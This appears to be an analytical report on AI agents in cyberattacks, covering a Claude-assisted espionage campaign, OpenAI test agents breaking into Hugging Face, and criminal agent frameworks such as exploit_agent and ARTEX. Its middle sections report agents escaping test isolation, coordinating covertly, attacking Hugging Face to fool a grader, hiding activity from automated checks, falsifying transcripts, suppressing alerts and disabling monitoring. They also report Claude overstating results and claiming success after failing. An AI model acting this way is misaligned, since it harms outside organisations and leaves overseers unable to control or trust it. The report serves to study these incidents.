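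The group's working hours are also evidence about Claude's autonomy. CyberScoop reports that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, whereas an agent that could run the campaign alone would not need to stop in the evening. The schedule suggests that Claude soon ran out of things to do without an operator, or that the operators let it run only while they could watch.

### Who did what

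Before the first attack, people built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security tools and kept the operation moving. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. An operator then entered a target and pressed a button.

Anthropic divides the operation into six stages.

| Stage | What the agent did | What the operators did |
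|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Directed the work and reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws, prepared and tested an exploit, and used it once approved | Reviewed the agent's report and approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected login details, tested them and entered other systems | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
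| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

Claude did much more than give advice. It kept track of separate targets over several days, and operators could resume an attack without reconstructing what had already happened. Earlier in 2025, according to Klein, attackers copied and pasted text from chatbots to build malicious software.

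But unlike AISI's range attempts, the attack did not run unattended from start to finish. Claude reported its findings and waited for a person to review them before testing the target's defences. Klein concluded that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

The approvals don't prove that Claude couldn't have continued alone. A spy agency would probably want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign government even if its AI agent never made a mistake, because the diplomatic consequences could be serious. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" an operator at several points, but this could mean that Claude needed the help or that the attackers had set up the system to require it.

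Anthropic's report also leaves unclear how much of the planning Claude did. In one passage, Claude divides the attack into tasks for other copies of itself, but in the next, the framework's own logic tracks the attack and moves it from stage to stage. If people wrote that logic in advance, some of what looks like Claude's initiative came from them.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic's report says that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". Anthropic's blog post of the same name applies the figure to "the campaign", and Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's "tasks". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out the first difference and says it is unclear whether Anthropic was rewording the same claim. The wording matters because choosing whom to spy on is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work.

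Anthropic bases the estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. The details it published allow several other calculations. The first row below assumes six human decisions and 2,000 requests by the agent, since Anthropic says only that there were "thousands" of requests at the peak.

| What one counts | Agent's share |
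|---|---|
| Individual actions | 99.7% |
| Working time in Anthropic's two examples | 95–97% |
| Labour saved, if one operator replaces a team of ten | 90% |
| Choice of targets and approval of major steps | 0% |

In the first of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, against five to 20 minutes for the operator. (The table pairs the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.)

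The labour row comes closest to Anthropic's figure. It relies on Klein's estimate, which Graham called preliminary, that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. None of the rows includes the work of building the framework. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating how much work it takes to attack one more target, but misleading if the question is whether AI can run an operation without people.

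The speed of the requests is weak evidence of autonomy. Anthropic says the pace, often several requests a second, proves that the attackers used an autonomous model. (Its post originally said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.) No person could type that fast, but an ordinary program can send requests at that speed in an order a person set in advance.

The blog post also says that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", a count that doesn't appear in the full report. The count is presumably per target, since the operators had to choose about 30 targets. It fits the table of stages, and CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

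A few decisions can matter more than all the other work. Suppose an attack takes 50 actions and the agent performs 45 of them without a mistake. People perform the other five: they choose the target, approve the break-in, judge whether the stolen login details are genuine, authorise entry to a sensitive system and decide what to take. Suppose also that these five decisions are independent and that each has two options, one of which ruins the attack.

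Operators who toss a coin each time: 0.5^5 ≈ 3% chance of success

Operators who are right 95% of the time: 0.95^5 ≈ 77% chance of success

The agent performs 90% of the actions in both cases, but the attack's success depends entirely on the people.

GTG-1002's real decisions may have been easier. If the right answer was almost always "yes", an agent that approved its own plans would have done nearly as well as the human operators. Anthropic's account doesn't include the information needed to check this, which is how often the operators overruled Claude and what would have happened if they hadn't.

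Ordinary programmers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An agent doing a large share of the work can therefore be a sign of a skilled operator.

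### Invented credentials and other limits

Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham told Congress that it also sometimes reported success when it had failed. Operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

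Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. An agent can find out whether a password works by trying it, though a failed attempt may alert a defender. The agent will find it harder to recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public or isn't worth stealing, because it needs to know what its employer already has and wants. The operators knew that better than Claude did.

Anthropic's two examples show very little time for such checks. Ten minutes is enough to approve a plan, but not to verify four hours of work by an agent that often exaggerates. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic suggests, or they did some of the checking elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so its data would not show an operator testing a password by hand or showing a document to a colleague. Its estimate that people contributed 10 to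 20% of the effort is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Graham named another limit, which was that the campaign used no fundamentally new attack methods. Claude applied known ones to many targets at once.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would like to see logs and asked why the models would give these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users get refusals and nonsense. His question is partly mistaken, because Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and the attackers also got a lot of nonsense. His request for logs is much stronger, because they would show what Claude did unprompted and where people corrected it.

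Other critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detect the off-the-shelf methods it described.

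Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations but doesn't let the public check the report. Published indicators could help a victim confirm that an attack took place, but they would provide little evidence of whether Claude or a person had decided on the next step.

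Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more detail on which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Without the comparison with standard tools, readers can't tell whether some of the 80 to 90% is work that attackers automated long ago.

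Bob Rudis, of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, thought the report was mostly a "well-packaged demonstration of trends we've already known about for years". He accepted that AI made attacks faster for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably cut their labour costs, but he didn't think this meaningfully changed the threat. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic mainly about how much the campaign matters. But if a group is limited by its supply of skilled staff, needing one operator instead of ten could let it attack many more organisations, even with familiar methods. The investor and former security executive Michael Coates made a similar argument at the December hearing, but he took his facts about the campaign from Anthropic's report, so his testimony doesn't confirm them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also treated the campaign as serious and the use of open-source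 tools as unsurprising.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture (rules that favour the companies being regulated). The case was politically useful to Anthropic, since Graham cited it in testimony that also argued for limits on chip exports to China. But the company also had to admit that spies had used its product and that it took up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack to detect them. The critics give good reasons to distrust Anthropic's emphasis, but not to think that it invented the campaign.

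By the end of November, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) had called the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". These more modest terms fit the division of labour better than Anthropic's claim that the operation ran "without substantial human intervention".

### Later evidence

The general claim that agents can do most of the hands-on work of an intrusion while people direct them has become more credible since 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This time Anthropic published indicators with its case studies. But the cases come from the same company, which selected them because they were notable,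 so they don't show how common such attacks are.

GreyNoise, Rudis's own firm, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Its *Agents Gone Wild* describes as "AI-orchestrated" an August 2026 campaign that the firm observed through its own sensors. One objection in 2025 was that agents couldn't complete multi-step tasks without human input. AISI's range results show that they now can, at least on networks where nobody responds.

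None of this confirms the 80 to 90% figure or the details of GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, relies on the same one or two sources throughout, so it isn't independent support. Anthropic now calls the group "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025, though this may only be a change of style.

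Humans may already do a smaller share of the work in newer groups' attacks. According to Anthropic's September report, anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the scaffolding behind such attacks. GTG-1002's operators had to build their own scaffolding, which Klein considered the hardest part of the operation.

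## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they chose the target themselves, whereas in the 2025 espionage campaign people chose the targets and approved each break-in. OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it had ended.

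Two long reports published on 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI wrote one, a technical account of its own systems and of the damage. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

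### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability.

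On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. The following evening, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents shared. Others answered, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the same service.

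On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. By the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on that server, and hundreds had dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they went from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging platform.

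At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The damage to customers seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. It could have done much more harm with the access it had.

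Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to examine its agents, which by then had also taken control of part of its research systems. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

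### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded most of the agents had a different aim.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and it led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

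METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. Most of the 100 showed some interest in both, so the two explanations overlap.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about this grader, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The agents had little chance of discovering this, because OpenAI shut each one down after it submitted an answer. Still, like the simulated shopkeepers, they kept acting on a false belief, and here hundreds of agents shared it for days.

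OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, whereas METR found that they never discovered a general way to fool the grader in the period it studied. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means access to Hugging Face. The agents were very good at breaking in, but nothing they gained from it helped with their test.

The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. METR found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One weighed the objection and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it thought this would be manipulating a person, though it was using a hacked system at the time. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human,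 but none did.

### How hundreds of agents worked together

A team of agents did worse than a single agent in TheAgentCompany's simulated software firm. The agents in the July break-in cooperated much better, although OpenAI had given them no tool for doing so. They divided the attack into separate jobs, shared files and set up personal mailboxes. They also developed rules for vetoing risky actions, with mixed results. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

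A single agent coordinated much of the research into cheating and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

Sharing discoveries can make an unlikely attack likely. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out each step, independent of the other steps and the other agents.

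One agent alone: 0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

500 agents that share every discovery: (1 − 0.99^500)^5 ≈ 97%

If the 500 agents worked separately, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 1 in 20 million. These figures are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. But the attack did develop this way. One agent found the credentials and the first way to extract data, another was the first to run commands, and hundreds continued from there.

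METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The number of agents can also make the effort seem larger than it was. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, an average of only about 25 for each of the 700 agents. Unless its records are missing a lot, many of the agents must have spent most of their time reading messages, discussing plans or repeating what others had done.

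### What METR could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR saw date from 7 July or later. The period excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or how the behaviour arose in training.

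About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so METR could not run it. METR could read what the agents had done, but could not test whether the same model would do it again in a slightly different situation.

The records were also far too long for three people to read in six days at OpenAI's offices. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR cannot rule out that the model lied. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents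 had falsified, although all the examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of computing and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its wording.

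The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the report. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimates that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

### What people had supplied

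Nobody at OpenAI directed the attack, but the company unintentionally supplied most of what the agents needed: the models, the computing it paid for, and a task that consisted of breaking into software. The agents were also weakly isolated, because they shared a service that let them talk to one another and reach the internet.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that the model had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, and that it tried to do so more often as training went on. An earlier unauthorised message board was also running during part of the training. The model had therefore practised some of this behaviour before the test began.

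The test then gave many agents a reason to cheat. Of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents had no obvious way to report that a task was impossible, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing power to keep trying for days.

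OpenAI also had several chances to stop, but it missed or did not act on the warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, staff discovered that someone or something had gained full control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

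Security lapses by outsiders also helped the agents. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public, and the agents used another company's poorly protected application as a staging post.

OpenAI says that its commercial products have protections these agents lacked. In its preliminary experiments, adding its coding product's instructions and software could cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside their task by more than 99%. These protections make a repeat less likely with an ordinary customer's agent, but not with a downloaded model that lacks them.

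### How far the attack was end to end

The break-in is the strongest case so far of AI agents choosing a target on their own. The agents decided that Hugging Face was worth attacking, got in from outside and spread through its network without anyone approving or correcting their actions. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, the target was a real company, whose staff eventually removed the agents. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack "the first instance of something quite autonomous doing something like that", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

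OpenAI writes that the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments". The word "hardened" matters because OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber level also includes hardened targets. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws. But they started with credentials that anyone could have found, and the case doesn't show whether they could have entered a company whose users had been more careful.

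Unlike a spy or criminal, the agents also didn't need to keep their access for long. When Hugging Face cut them off, one of the remaining agents blamed the errors on an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Agents were more persistent inside OpenAI, where on 19 July some running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

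The agents also did not have to make money or pay for their computing. They had no use for most of what they took, and selling it or demanding a ransom would have required buyers, payments and negotiation. OpenAI has not published what the attack cost. If each of the 700 agents had used as much computing as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network, which cost $168, the total would have been about $118,000. This estimate excludes the tens of thousands of other agents without which the board might never have formed.

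Finally, the agents faced no consequences if someone traced them. They sometimes disguised what they were doing to get past automatic checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. They left the name of one of OpenAI's servers in Hugging Face's records, and a similar trace would have led the police to a criminal group.

The case also can't supply a success rate, because it was one attack that came out of a very large number of runs, and nobody knows how often the same conditions would produce another. But it probably wasn't a fluke, since agents had gained control of the shared service in June and did so again in July.

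### Other unrequested actions

OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face in May, when some of them were in training for unrelated work. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes another case, from June, which California alleges in a lawsuit. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. The table lists some cases other than the July attack.

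| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| June | OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites | California's complaint, reported by IBTimes UK |
| 19 July | OpenAI agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research systems | OpenAI |
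| By late July | Anthropic's agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks | METR, reported by The Decoder |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot | California's complaint, reported by IBTimes UK |

These cases vary a lot in seriousness, and no court has yet tested the allegations in California's complaint. The September case had minor effects but is relevant to how well agents are supervised. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. This happened after the company had strengthened its security.

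According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, and that Astra played no part in the attack. But the model that regained access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a whole community or a large number of people. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety.

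Bonta also called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of those cases public. This doesn't mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court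 could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem all the big AI companies have found. It pointed to the reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. METR's list of incidents at other companies supports the first part of this answer, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI let the June run continue or restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI's report is the best public evidence on both decisions, and the state may use it in court. The case could also reveal details of the more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public when Bonta sued.

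## Criminal attacks run by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, criminals began to give AI agents whole stages of their attacks. Unlike OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, criminals have to make money and avoid the police. The most independent system found so far is exploit_agent, which Google reported in November. It could go from a published software fix to an attempted break-in without anyone directing the steps. People still chose whom to attack and obtained the AI models, and in nearly every case they had to turn what the agents stole into money.

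### From an AI-built exploit to a six-hour theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reports every few months on how attackers use AI. It draws on its own monitoring and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Because the same team writes every report, the series shows change over time better than a single announcement would.

The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal had developed with AI. Several criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attack. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so an intruder still needed a valid password.

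Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped, mainly because of how the code looked. The code had a textbook layout, far more explanation than a criminal needs and an invented severity score. These signs can't show whether the model did the job after one request or weeks of guidance. Either way, people would have been the ones to launch the attack.

The September issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes agents doing more of the attacking than before. Mandiant investigated a theft from the second quarter of the year by someone who probably wanted money. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The agents looked for weak systems elsewhere, fixed technical problems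 as they came up, and collected thousands of login credentials belonging to other organisations. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours.

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the system needed no manual intervention at any stage. But Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that Google also wrote that it had "not yet observed" attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. Both statements can be true because a person had already made the first break-in and supplied the playbooks.

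In the 2025 espionage campaign, building the framework took people more work than any other part. In this theft, the attacker built a framework and finished using it within a working day.

### exploit_agent

The 16 November issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, reported activity that Google had not yet seen in September. Its main example was exploit_agent, a group of agents connected to several AI models.

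A published software fix reveals roughly where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. exploit_agent watched popular web applications for fixes, then worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* stresses that these were not zero-days, because the makers had already fixed the flaws. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google considers working from a fix easier for a model than finding an unknown flaw, because the model can concentrate on a small amount of material. The case therefore isn't evidence that criminals have an agent with the zero-day abilities in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

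Google found the system on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that the server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for the later stages of an intrusion. A Russian-language comment in a configuration file labelled the keys for the AI models as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The data about victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

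The word "pilot" suggests the operator was still testing the system. NTN24 mentions another Russian comment, an instruction to whoever sets up the system to enter the keys in the file and not in the chat. It reads like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so AI may also have helped build exploit_agent, but this is a guess from one line.

The server is good evidence that the system existed and that its operator had stolen data, but weaker evidence that the operator used the system to steal it. NDTV points out that Google does not link any particular exploit by the agent to the stolen data, name the operator or give the number of victims. The server also held a script for guessing passwords, which the operator could have used to get the data instead.

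Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in Google's group, went further when she spoke to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. She called it the first example the group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, telling the same publication that the system was set up to reach "an attempted break-in". The difference matters because nobody has published a success rate, and the system could leave much the same files behind whether it got into one website in ten or one in 10,000.

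It is also unclear how much the operator did before and after the automated part. Somebody obtained the keys and set up the server. The agent may have run the scripts for exploring a victim's network, or a person may have started them by hand once the agent found a way in.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from Google's report. CyberScoop published Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, while Infosecurity Magazine published *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The second article gives Google's forecast as three to six months, and OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* gives it as one to three months. The headlines conflict less than they seem to, because exploit_agent automated the first part of an attack, finding and using a flaw, while Google's forecast concerns sophisticated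 intrusions that agents carry through to the attacker's goal. An end-to-end criminal attack was therefore still a prediction in November.

This is also only the first case that Google found, and Google found it because the operator was careless. A more careful criminal could have been running something similar for months.

### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign against PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software, had already suggested that defenders may have little time to respond. Two serious flaws in the company's product became public in late August. OKDiario reports that researchers had working AI-made exploits within a day. After four days, an attacker used the flaws against hundreds of organisations.

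TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* attributes its account of the campaign to GreyNoise. The attacker went from a first foothold to control of a victim's whole network within minutes. The campaign seems to be the August one that GreyNoise called "AI-orchestrated", but TechRadar says only that the attacker "likely" used AI to build the exploits and compile the list of targets. Information Age reports the same use of AI without the word "likely".

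A skilled team could write an exploit in four days without AI, and attackers have long used ordinary programs to reach hundreds of targets at once, so neither the speed nor the number of targets proves that AI was involved. The researchers' one-day exploits are better evidence of what a model can contribute, though people checked the results.

### ARTEX and the FBI's warning

Most criminals can download a system like exploit_agent instead of building one. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user states an objective in plain language and a set of agents pursues it. A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

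On 13 November the FBI warned that a variety of attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, in sectors from banking to energy. The FBI said the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). In Microsoft's data, some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access (Soha, *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*). The FBI did not say how many organisations attackers had broken into in total.

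ARTEX has no model of its own. It can use Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but attackers mostly chose the Flash models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI as saying they chose these models because they are capable, cheap and show no visible guardrails when the user presents the attack as a test. This means that the safeguards on the strongest American models can't have done much to stop these attackers, and that the campaigns didn't depend on a model as strong as Astra.

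The largest case began with ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service many firms use. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA report that the break-in gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But a later FBI statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), uses the same figure for "attempted authentication", or attempts to log in. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 customers whose systems the attackers had entered, about 7% of the number first reported.

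iAfrica gives similar figures for Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike follows. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, or under 5%. The Vanguard USA instead reports that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The 140 may be a count of attempts in part of the campaign, but the two reports don't settle it.

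These percentages are the closest thing to success rates for agents in real attacks. They are rough, because victims don't always notice a break-in, and because all the ConnectWise customers were exposed through one supplier. But a low rate matters less to an attacker who can try many targets:

expected break-ins = number of targets × success rate

Suppose a team of people can attack 20 organisations carefully and gets into a quarter of them, for a total of five victims. Vapor Panda had nine victims, with a success rate less than a fifth as high. Vanderlee told Information Age that greater reach will probably make up for any fall in success rates. Andon Market can't make up for bad management through greater reach, because it has one store and pays rent whether it sells anything or not.

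People were involved in at least one ARTEX case. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In another case, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents against three large Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

### The instructions that Symantec captured

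Symantec, a security company, found an agent with a more ambitious design but never saw it attack a victim. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left unprotected on the internet. During the summer, attackers mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

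The instructions described about 74 tools and told the model to find new targets, break in, steal data, and install software that uses the victims' computers to earn cryptocurrency. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. The model's owner would have paid for the computing.

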